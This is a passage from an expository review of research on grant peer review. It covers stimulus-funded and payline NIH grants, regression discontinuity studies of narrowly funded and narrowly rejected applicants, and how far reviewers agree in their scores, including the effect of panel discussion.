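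Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared two groups of new R01 grants that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded in fiscal year 2009: 458 that had met the payline and 165 that received funding only because of the stimulus. They counted papers up to May 2014 and adjusted each paper's citations for subject, article type and year.

| | Met the payline | Stimulus only |
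|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers | 3,895 | 996 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| Middle half of grants | 0.75–4.10 | 0.73–4.68 |

The difference in impact per million dollars was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.61), and remained so after adjustment for other differences between the grants. This does not show that the institute could have moved its payline without losing anything because, as Wang notes, the study did not establish that the two groups were equivalent.

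Results vary so widely within each group that the study could easily have missed a real difference. A rough calculation from the quartiles puts the stimulus grants' median anywhere from about 20% below to 40% above the payline grants'. The average scores of the two groups were probably 12 or 13 percentile points apart, which corresponds to about 18% fewer citations in Li and Agha's main model. A study of this size would miss a gap that large more often than not. To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. With a limit of 10% either way, they would need roughly 3,000 grants in each group.

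Measuring impact per dollar probably favored the stimulus grants too, because it tends to make smaller grants look better. The stimulus grants produced about 6.0 papers each, compared with 8.5 for the payline grants, but with a little over half the money. Many of the payline grants had also only just finished by May 2014, so some of their papers had not yet appeared.

The institute also did not choose the stimulus projects at random. According to its spending plan, the NHLBI looked for R01 applications between the 15.1 and 25th percentiles that could make significant advances with a two-year grant, and went as far as the 35th percentile only for early-career scientists. The comparison therefore shows how a hand-picked group just beyond the payline performed, but provides no information about the worse half of the scale.

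A larger study, *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014), did find a gap. It compared 2,790 stimulus projects from across the NIH with 9,866 regular projects that had applied under the same funding announcements, judging each project by the citations to its most cited paper. Stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations, or 13.8% fewer per dollar. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample, but no more likely than regular projects to produce nothing. Among projects that started between May and September 2009, the gap in citations was larger, at about 14%.

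Park and colleagues did not have the review scores, so they could not compare projects just on either side of the payline. Their regular group includes the strongest proposals of the year, which would widen the gap between regular and stimulus projects. The regular projects also had more time, since only 35% were due to end within two years, compared with 97% of the stimulus projects. Measuring output per dollar doesn't fully correct for this difference. The average cost they report for a regular project is about $364,000, which looks more like one year's funding than the whole grant. If so, dividing by cost would make the longer projects look more productive than they were.

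The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for the characteristics of projects and investigators. They suggest that the NIH may have limited insight beyond what these characteristics reveal. But the strongest control was the number of different authors on the project's papers, and a project that publishes more papers will usually have more authors. Controlling for it removes part of the outcome they were trying to explain, so this result is weak evidence that reviewers add nothing.

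The two studies are compatible. The margin of error in Danthi and colleagues' study easily covers a gap as large as the one Park and colleagues found, and the two studies' measures lean in opposite directions. Together, the studies suggest that projects somewhat beyond the payline were not dramatically worse than those within it.

### What a real test would need

Lindner and Nakamura set three conditions for a valid test. The funder would have to choose projects at random from the whole range of scores, and the investigators would have to carry them out without changes prompted by the review. Someone would then have to measure the validity of the results as well as their influence.

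The second condition seems too strict for most purposes. Funders usually negotiate changes to projects, and they need to know which projects will succeed after that negotiation. It would be enough for funders to treat every project alike, without cutting budgets more deeply for projects with worse scores. For the third condition, experts who did not know the original scores could judge the finished work, and other laboratories could try to replicate some of the main findings.

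Following up rejected proposals would be cheaper than funding them at random, but few data connect rejected applications to later papers. Gallo and Glisson describe studies that instead use applicants' later publication records to estimate how often funders reject people who go on to do well. One study put this error rate at 32–48%. But a successful scientist may have dropped the rejected idea, so these figures don't show whether the panel misjudged the proposal. Even complete records would lack outcomes for some proposals, because those that found no money elsewhere might never have been carried out. Wang found that the few public sets of individual reviewers' scores for unfunded applications are small and include no outcomes, and used rejected conference papers instead.

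Random funding avoids these problems, and the experiment could be fairly small. About 200 projects drawn from the whole range of scores would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, if the analysis used ranks or logarithms to limit the influence of a few huge successes. Two hundred projects is around 6% of the new R01s the NIH funded in a typical year in Lindner and Nakamura's data. The agency would have to exclude unsafe or unethical proposals, and it would knowingly fund some that its reviewers considered poor. About half of the 200 would come from the part of the scale that panels don't normally discuss.

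## What do barely funded and barely rejected applicants tell us?

A payline creates something close to a randomized experiment. If a funder supports every proposal up to the 15th percentile, applicants at the 15th and 16th have nearly equal scores, but only one of them gets the money. Economists and sociologists have used such cutoffs to estimate how a grant affects a scientist's career, and the cutoffs work well for that. They are much less useful for testing whether reviewers can predict success, because reviewers gave the applicants on either side of the line almost the same score.

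### The jump and the slope

The method, called regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cutoff to estimate the effect of crossing it. With grants, it works like this:

1. Put all the applicants in order of their review scores and mark the cutoff.
2. Choose an outcome, such as the papers each applicant publishes over the next five years.
3. Fit one line to the outcomes of the rejected applicants and another to those of the winners.
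4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. This is the estimated effect of winning, for applicants near the cutoff.

In the simplest version, one equation does all of this:

expected output = a + b × score + c × funded

"Funded" is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else, and a higher score is better. c is the jump at the cutoff, and b is the slope on either side of it.

The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff differ only in whether they were funded. This is usually plausible, because applicants can't control their scores precisely and tiny score differences are mostly luck. Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the two groups' earlier records. They also look for an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff, which would suggest that someone had raised the scores of favored applicants to get them funded.

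Suppose that rejected applicants with the worst scores go on to publish 8 papers each, and that the number rises steadily as scores improve, to 10 just below the cutoff. Just above the cutoff it is 11, and it rises steadily to 13 among the best scores. If applicants are spread evenly across the scores, the winners average 12 papers and the losers 9. The grants account for 1 of those 3 extra papers, the jump at the cutoff. The funder can credit its panel only with the other 2, which come from the steady rise with better scores and would have been there even if nobody had received a grant.

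The slope, rather than the jump, shows how well the scores predict success. If a grant helps everyone equally, the jump would be the same whether the panel had perfect foresight or scored at random.

Few studies have enough applicants right at the funding cutoff, so many compare everyone within a band around it. The difference between the funded and rejected groups then reflects any tendency for better-scored proposals to succeed more often, as well as the effect of funding. If the difference is zero, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether the reviewers had no foresight within that band, the money did little, or the rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

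The slope is also imperfect evidence, because researchers usually measure a scientist's whole output. A steep slope therefore shows that reviewers favored productive people, but it is only indirect evidence that they favored good projects.

### A grant often adds little to a scientist's output

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase over the about 14 papers these applicants would have published without it. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the market for research funding is competitive, so a scientist who narrowly misses an NIH grant can often get money elsewhere.

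If this is right, the money cannot explain a large gap between winners and losers, since it would raise the winners' output by perhaps only 7%. But the estimate comes from American biomedical research, where other funding may be unusually plentiful. It also covers only a scientist's total output, and the grant may have decided which project the scientist worked on even if it hardly changed the number of papers.

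Studies of younger scientists have found much the same. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that successful applicants in the United Kingdom later raised more research income than unsuccessful ones, but that there was no other overall difference in academic output. Women who were funded, however, gained more citations and influence than women who were rejected.

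*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that, among medical researchers in Russia, the winners' output grew no faster than that of rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the study attributes it to the winners already publishing more when they applied. Young scientists who already publish a lot tend to increase their output faster as they mature, so the winners would have pulled ahead even without the grants.

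### A Dutch program with a strict cutoff

The clearest evidence on both the jump and the slope comes from the Netherlands. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined the Veni, a €250,000 grant for recent PhD graduates. Every winner had a better evaluation score than every loser, so Bol and colleagues could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

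Applicants whom the panels ranked higher had more publications, more citations and a higher h-index, both before and after the competition. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. None of the three measures jumped at the funding cutoff, so the grant itself had no visible effect on them.

The Dutch rankings therefore had some predictive validity, and the money can't explain it. It is less clear whether they had any value added, because rank was related to impact in the same way before the competition as after it. A panel that ranked applicants only by their publication lists might have produced a similar pattern. The results perhaps hint that the panels knew more than the lists showed. A recent PhD's publication list is short and depends a lot on luck, so a ranking based only on it should match past impact better than it predicts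 later impact. Bol and colleagues saw no such difference, but they were not testing for value added and did not adjust the later figures for the earlier record.

Careers did jump at the cutoff:

| | Just rejected | Just funded |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near misses, not counting the Veni itself. Part of the reason is that the near misses were less likely to apply again. Among applicants for the mid-career grant, 25% of the near misses and 44% of the narrow winners won it. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners but still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all near misses would have won, instead of 10%. The difference in application rates explains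 roughly a third to a half of the gap in how often the two groups won the mid-career grant, depending on which group's success rate is used. The rest may come from the prestige of the first grant, or from the time it gave winners to write a better second proposal.

Given these figures, a funder can't show that its panels spotted talent by pointing out that its winners went on to win more grants and become professors. Those later successes are partly an effect of the funder's own decisions.

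### Funders that make exceptions

Many funders, including the NIH, don't follow the scores as strictly as the Veni program does. Comparing funded and unfunded applicants with similar scores can then be misleading, because staff had some reason for choosing the ones they funded. If staff chose applicants who were more likely to succeed anyway, as they may have done with the 2009 stimulus grants, the comparison overstates the effect of the funding.

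A variant called fuzzy regression discontinuity can handle some exceptions. It compares applicants who scored just above the line with those who scored just below it, whether or not they were funded. Suppose a funder supports 80% of the applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below it, and the group above the line publishes an average of 0.6 more papers per applicant. Crossing the line raised the chance of funding by 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 / 0.6, or one additional paper.

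Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line works only if the chance of funding changes sharply there. If it rises only from 45% to 55%, the researcher has to divide the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.1, which also multiplies any difference due to chance by ten. If staff choose freely which proposals to fund, there is no line to use.

A later replication of the Dutch study ran into this problem because most of the programs it covered had no hard cutoff. It used 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. The replication team estimated each effective threshold from the actual funding decisions, then compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. The two groups of applicants had similar ages, publication counts and citation rates, but whatever led a funder to choose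 one close application over another could still have affected later success.

Overall, 26% of applicants who had won early-career funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had not. Near the funding threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the team estimated a roughly 9% chance that the true difference was zero or negative. The gap near the threshold varied widely between funders. In Luxembourg, where the funder encourages follow-up applications, 46% of those narrowly funded won again, compared with 14% of those narrowly rejected. At Canada's health research agency, the narrowly rejected applicants did better, with 50% winning later funding compared with 38% of those narrowly funded.

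Most of the overall 11-point gap therefore seems to reflect differences between the applicants, which the early reviewers had partly detected. This is weaker support for peer review than it sounds, because a second panel awarded the later grants and may have made the same mistakes as the first.

The replication also suggests that winners get more later grants mainly because they apply more. In the team's model, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years if funded and a 29% chance if rejected. Earlier funding did not consistently raise reviewers' scores for later applications.

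### Does a near miss make scientists better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reached a more surprising result with NIH data. They compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, all scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose R01 applications, submitted between 1990 and 2005, scored within five points of the cutoff. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier papers and citations, and scores did not cluster significantly on either side of the cutoff.

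Rejection drove some applicants out of the NIH system. A year later, near misses were 11.2 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to still be active in it. But over the next five years, 16.1% of papers by the near misses who stayed were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. These near misses also published about as many papers as the winners, even though they received $290,000 less from the NIH on average.

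Wang and colleagues conclude that failure probably made these scientists stronger. Their smallest p-values, which are below 0.001, overstate the certainty of the evidence because they come from tests that treat every paper as independent, when one scientist's papers tend to do well or badly together. The study's fuzzy regression discontinuity estimates for the same outcomes have p-values of 0.041 and 0.046.

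These results also don't show that the NIH funded the wrong people, because the two groups had almost the same scores and the reviewers had barely expressed a preference. Wang and colleagues also looked at clear winners, whose scores were well inside the cutoff. These scientists had much better records than the near misses beforehand and performed about as well as them afterwards. This implies that they did better than the narrow winners, as we would expect if the scores had some ability to predict success.

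The bigger problem is that the comparison includes only people who stayed. Imagine ten narrow winners and ten near misses. In each group one scientist goes on to average 10 citations per paper, another 20, and so on up to 100. Both groups average 55, so rejection has made nobody better or worse. Now suppose that the near misses apply again only if their work is going very well, while the winners apply more often and regardless of how it is going:

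| | Citations per paper of those who reapply | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 80, 90, 100 | 90 |
| Narrow winners | 10, 30, 50, 60, 80, 100 | 55 |

Someone who studied only the reapplicants would find that near misses did far better, although the whole effect comes from who reapplied.

Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed narrow winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still did better. But this procedure can leave a gap even when rejection has no effect. In the example, dropping the three weakest winners leaves 60, 80 and 100, which average 80, still below the near misses' average of 90.

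The procedure gives a true worst case only if everyone who stays after a rejection would also have stayed after a win. The scientists with 90 citations per paper break this condition, because the one who lost applied again and the one who won did not. This could easily happen in practice, since a successful scientist with a grant has less need of another.

The 14-program replication also points to selection. Among all applicants near the threshold, whether or not they reapplied, the near misses' and narrow winners' later papers had similar citation rates. The near misses were ahead only among those who applied again five years later. Their papers from those years had 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the narrow winners' papers. The near misses who reapplied had also been slightly ahead before the first decision, at 4.79 against 4.24, though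 that difference could be chance. With a ten-year gap between applications, the advantage disappeared at every funder.

Selection is therefore the more likely explanation, but the replication does not prove it. The replication includes no NIH grants, and the near misses' advantage was significant on its own only at the Austrian funder. Wang and colleagues also found no difference in earlier records between the near misses and narrow winners who stayed at the NIH.

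### Winners against the best of the rejected

An older group of European studies compared winners with the strongest applicants who lost, regardless of their review scores. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) examined applications to the Dutch research council for the social sciences from 2003 to 2005. The 275 winners averaged 36 citations to their papers from the previous three years, and the 911 losers averaged 16. But the 277 best-performing losers averaged 48. The researchers concluded that the council could screen out weak applicants but could not pick the best of those who remained.

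This comparison is heavily biased against the council because it selects rejected applicants for their strong records and then compares those records with the winners'. If past citations and the council's ranking both followed bell curves, the two would have to correlate at about 0.6 for the winners to match the best rejected applicants. A council that gave real weight to the proposals would seldom come near that. The result mainly shows that the council did not fund people according to their citations, which it was never meant to do.

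*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) extends the comparison to papers published after the decision, so it tests prediction. It uses the Dutch applications in psychology and economics, plus two European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) programs studied earlier in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008). The best losers are the rejected applicants with the highest citation rates before applying, equal in number to the winners. The table gives average citations per applicant, for papers from roughly three years before and three years after.

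| Program | Winners, before | Best losers, before | Winners, after | Best losers, after | All losers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch psychology (119 winners) | 65.6 | 76.5 | 65.3 | 71.3 | 41.6 |
| Dutch economics (46) | 14.5 | 25.5 | 12.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| EMBO postdoctoral fellowships (130) | 267.5 | 278.2 | 171.1 | 178.5 | 111.9 |
| EMBO young group leaders (39) | 358.1 | 632.7 | 196.5 | 161.2 | 114.1 |

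In all four programs, the winners later drew more citations than the losers as a whole, but the difference was significant only at EMBO. None of the later differences between the winners and the best losers was significant.

Among the young group leaders, the best rejected applicants had 77% more citations than the funded applicants before the decision and 18% fewer after it. Some fall was inevitable, because selecting people for exceptional numbers also selects for good luck, which doesn't last. But losing that luck should only have brought them down towards the funded applicants' level, not below it. The committee may have noticed something that citations don't measure, or the award may have helped those who received it. With 39 people in each group, the reversal could also be due to chance.

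Bornmann and colleagues also counted as an error any winner whose later h-index was no higher than the median loser's. The error rate was 36% among the young group leaders, 53% in psychology, 56% among the EMBO fellows and 63% in economics. Choosing at random would give a rate somewhat above 50%, because ties count as errors and most of these scientists had such low h-indexes that ties were common. The last three rates are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, although the averages in the table show that at least the EMBO fellowship committee did better than chance.

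The winners in these programs all received money, so the later figures reflect both the committees' judgment and the effect of the awards. A strict cutoff would have let researchers separate the two, but the Dutch council did not apply one to its referees' scores. It funded some applications that referees had rated poorly and regularly rejected others they had rated highly.

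## How far do reviewers agree about the same proposal?

Applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff differ mainly in luck, and much of that luck is which reviewers they got. Researchers can measure the effect of reviewer assignment by comparing the scores that different reviewers give the same proposal. In most studies that cover the full range of proposals, two reviewers' scores have a correlation between 0.2 and 0.35. The average of three or four reviewers' scores is considerably more reliable, but not enough to rank proposals of similar quality.

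### New reviewers for old proposals

The best-known experiment is by Cole, Cole and Simon (1981). They took 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, of which the NSF had recently funded half and rejected half. The National Academy of Sciences then collected a second set of reviews, again from about four reviewers per proposal. Cole and colleagues ranked the proposals by their average rating in each set and counted a reversal whenever a proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. This happened to a quarter of the proposals, compared with the half expected by chance alone. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its author, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

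Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that the word "reversal" made an ordinary result sound dramatic. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field, and the count of reversals adds no information to those correlations. He is right about the statistics, because if the averages follow bell curves, correlations of that size put 27–30% of proposals in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. Harnad also pointed out that NSF staff read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and that a sample with equal numbers of winners and losers does not represent a real competition.

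Luck matters more when a funder can support a smaller share of proposals. If two panels' average scores correlate at 0.6 and the funder can support only the top fifth of proposals, the second panel would reject about half of the proposals the first panel chose.

A cheaper method is to reuse the scores from a single competition. Wang describes a study by Graves and colleagues (2011) of 2,705 Australian applications, which simulated the results that other sets of reviewers might have produced. Of the 620 applications that had won funding, 59% lost in at least one simulation. Only 9% of all the applications won every time. A typical winner's chance of losing was lower than 59%, because an application that lost in one simulation out of a hundred counts toward that figure as much as one that lost in half of them. In a smaller study of the same kind, Mayo and colleagues (2006) found that the top-ranked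 proposal in a competition would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers had scored it.

### Two studies that found almost no agreement

More recent experiments with NIH applications showed much less agreement. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 real R01 applications in a mock NIH review. The researchers found no agreement among the reviewers, and wrote that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that the team found each reviewer internally consistent, but that different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

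Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a larger experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 applications, and every application received at least 21 reviews. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers, and least about the significance of the project. Raising the reliability of the significance rating to 0.5 would take at least 17 reviewers.

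All the applications in both experiments eventually won funding, because the NIH does not reveal which proposals it has rejected for good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this could explain the zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance from disagreement)

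If all the proposals are about equally good, the top of this fraction is close to zero, and so is the reliability, however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications of all qualities. Across the whole sample, the reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. Among only the best-scored two thirds of the applications, the estimated reliability fell to exactly zero.

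They are right that Pier and colleagues' result does not show that peer review is arbitrary, but their demonstration probably exaggerates how much agreement falls when weak applications are removed. They sorted the applications by average score and then measured agreement using those same scores. Dropping the worst averages pushes the remaining averages closer together, while the disagreement about each application stays roughly as large as before, so the estimate falls partly because of the method. In Pier and colleagues' mock review, an earlier panel had selected the applications and new reviewers scored them. In a bell-curve model with a reliability of 0.34 across the full range of applications, new reviewers' scores should still correlate at about 0.26 after three earlier reviewers have picked the best 70%. Even if the earlier reviewers had picked only the best 18%, the correlation would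 be about 0.21, above the upper end of Pier and colleagues' confidence interval (0 to 0.14).

The applications in the mock review were probably more varied than that too. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes what appears to be the same set of 25. The NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and rejected nine, and the reviewers saw the original versions of those nine. Forscher and colleagues likewise used the rejected first versions for half their sample.

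Part of the low agreement therefore needs another explanation. Both teams replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers could not rely on reputations. The reviewers also knew that no money depended on their scores. The 0.34 figure may also be a little high, because Erosheva and colleagues pooled applications from many study sections without adjusting for differences between them. If some sections score more generously than others, reviewers in the same section will appear to agree more than they do.

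Reviewers seem to agree more easily on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the weaker applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. The strict threshold explains part of this gap. If one reviewer rates a proposal fair and the other rates it deficient, both have rejected it, but if the ratings are excellent and good, the reviewers disagree about whether it is fundable. The reviewers' scores were actually further apart for the weaker applications.

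### Why the estimates differ so much

The newest and largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It reports reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of all the reviews an application received, usually between three and five. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), the scores of different reviewers correlate at only 0.24 across 2,267 applications to two British research councils. This is within the Norwegian range for a single review, so British and Norwegian reviewers seem to agree about equally well.

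Researchers mix up the reliability of single ratings and the reliability of average ratings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* describes a range of 0.18 to 0.37 for the NSF as the reliability of average ratings, while Erosheva and colleagues list the same range as the reliability of single ratings. The table separates the two kinds of figure.

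| Proposals | Source | One reviewer | Average of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, all qualities | Erosheva and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.61 (three reviewers) |
| UK research councils | Thelwall and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.49 (three, calculated) |
| Four Norwegian funders | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5 to 4.7 on average) |
| NIH, eventually funded | Forscher and colleagues | 0.08 (calculated) | 0.20 (three) |
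| NIH, eventually funded | Pier and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

How reliably reviewers rank proposals also depends on how widely the proposals' scores are spread. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers at the Norwegian foundation Dam typically differed from the average for their application by 0.54 points, the smallest gap of the four funders. At the Kavli Trust they differed by a full point, the largest. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores mostly fell in a narrow band, where even small disagreements could change the ranking. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement in a European Union fellowship program and suggested that this was partly due to the high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal gets close to full marks, reviewers can agree closely without telling the funder which ones are better.

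Scores also agree more when reviewers have seen the same opinions. In the British data, members of the final panels agreed more than the outside reviewers did, with a correlation of 0.38, although they scored only the proposals that had survived a first cut. Panelists may use the scale more consistently because each of them scores many proposals. But they had also read the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their 0.38 is not comparable with the 0.24 from reviewers who worked alone.

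Hesselberg and colleagues also found little about the reviewers that explained the disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in how far a review's score was from the average for its application. If the funders had corrected every reviewer's scores for harshness or leniency, disagreement would have fallen by only about 1.5%. Differences in how people use the scale, which Pier and colleagues noticed in their mock review, are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least in Norway. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular proposals.

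Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications. Training reviewers is not an obvious way to reduce disagreement. A recent Cochrane review, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, for grants and journals together, and no clear evidence that any method works.

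### How many reviewers would be enough?

A funder can always make scores more reliable by averaging more of them. Suppose that the total variance of single reviewers' scores is 1 and that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, as in the British data. Then 0.24 of the variance reflects what reviewers have in common about the proposals, and the other 0.76 is disagreement. Averaging three independent reviewers leaves the shared part alone and divides the disagreement by three:

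0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76/3) ≈ 0.49

The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one reviewer and n is the number of reviewers:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.24, five reviewers give 0.61 and twelve give 0.79. To reach 0.80, the funder needs thirteen.

We can check the formula against the NSF experiment. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) gives single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.37 for those proposals. Using these and the number of reviewers, the formula predicts correlations of 0.64 to 0.68 between the two sets of average ratings. The actual correlations were 0.60 to 0.66.

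Thirteen reviewers would mean more than four times the work of three, and the benefit would be smaller than it sounds. Only the part of a score that reviewers share can predict anything, so:

correlation of score with outcome = √reliability × correlation of the shared part with outcome

Predictive validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, which works out to a maximum of 0.70 with three reviewers and 0.90 with thirteen. The extra ten reviewers would raise the scores' correlation with later success by a little under 30%, whatever its starting value. The correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found among funded NIH grants would become roughly 0.12.

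Disagreement between reviewers therefore can't fully explain why NIH scores predict so little. Even if the scores in that narrow band had a reliability of only 0.2, removing all the noise would raise the correlation from 0.09 to 0.09/√0.2, or 0.20. The remaining weakness must have other causes, such as the narrow range of scores, the crudeness of citation counts, or a limit on what any group of experts can foresee.

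Close agreement among reviewers would not prove that they were right. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers agreed most about the investigator because they could count publications and earlier grants, which may or may not indicate good research.

Averaging also works best when everyone is trying to judge the same thing. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford gives the example of guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower, where the average of many guesses is often close to the truth. But when he analysed how reviewers scored proposals, he found a level of disagreement that looked irreducible, and he suspects that different reviewers are judging different things.

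If he is right, some disagreement is useful. A funder might send a proposal for a clinical trial to a statistician and a physician because each can spot mistakes the other would miss. Their scores may correlate poorly, yet their average could be a better forecast than that of two statisticians who agree. Harnad thought such disagreement was essential to science, and some researchers think a divided panel can be a sign of novel work. The formula treats all disagreement as noise, so it probably understates how much a well-chosen pair of reviewers can tell a funder.

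### What happens when reviewers talk

Panels usually discuss proposals before the final vote. Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement, but in the few experiments that sent the same proposals to more than one panel, it did not make different panels agree. This casts doubt on whether discussion can reduce errors without adding reviewers.

In Finland, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 health research applications. According to Wang, the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it.

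Pier and colleagues, in their 2017 study, filmed four mock NIH panels of eight to twelve experienced reviewers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| | Before discussion | After, assigned reviewers only | After, whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

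(The first row compares individuals and the second compares panel averages, so only the changes along each row are meaningful.)

On the NIH's scale, where 1 is best, three of the panels gave one application average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 before discussion and 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1 afterwards. The application would probably have been rejected with the first panel's final score, but might well have been funded with the third's.

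The recordings show how this can happen. In one case, all three assigned reviewers had announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and within moments all three had changed to 5, a worse score. Each panel worked out for itself what the scores meant, and the panels reached different conclusions. NIH procedure adds to the agreement within a panel, because the other members are expected to stay within the range of the assigned reviewers' final scores or announce that they are departing from it.

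The evidence that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other is weak. The comparison of panels before and after discussion covered only 12 applications, and the increase in disagreement could be due to chance (p = 0.051). We can be more confident that discussion does not bring panels much closer to agreement, because the Finnish study and a much larger experiment with conference papers found the same.

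The larger experiment took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, where 882 submitted papers each went to two independent committees. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If each committee used about four reviewers, 0.575 implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two individual reviewers' scores. That is about the same as for British grant proposals, although the NeurIPS reviewers were reading completed research. Cortes and Lawrence also found substantial variability in scores when they analyzed an experiment at the same conference.

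Discussion still affects which proposals get funded. Wang cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) of a large set of grant panels, in which discussion moved roughly one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Agreement statistics can't show whether those changes were improvements.

Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to show that agreement can rise while decisions get worse. They started with first-round scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers who change their minds nearly always raise a low score. They then simulated reviewers revising their scores in the same way without learning anything new about the papers. With the 2024 data, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 62.8% to 59.6%, probably because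 some of the low scores had been accurate. Reviewers in a real discussion may also learn something, such as that an apparent flaw was a misreading, but we can't tell from the scores alone how often this happens.

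## Are reviewers judging the idea, the applicant or the risk?

Reviewers in Forscher and colleagues' experiment agreed most about the investigator and least about the significance of the research. Scores may therefore predict success mainly because reviewers recognize productive scientists. Reviewers may also mark down good proposals that look risky, which would make their scores less useful for finding the rare projects that matter most.

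### Past output predicts better than the percentile

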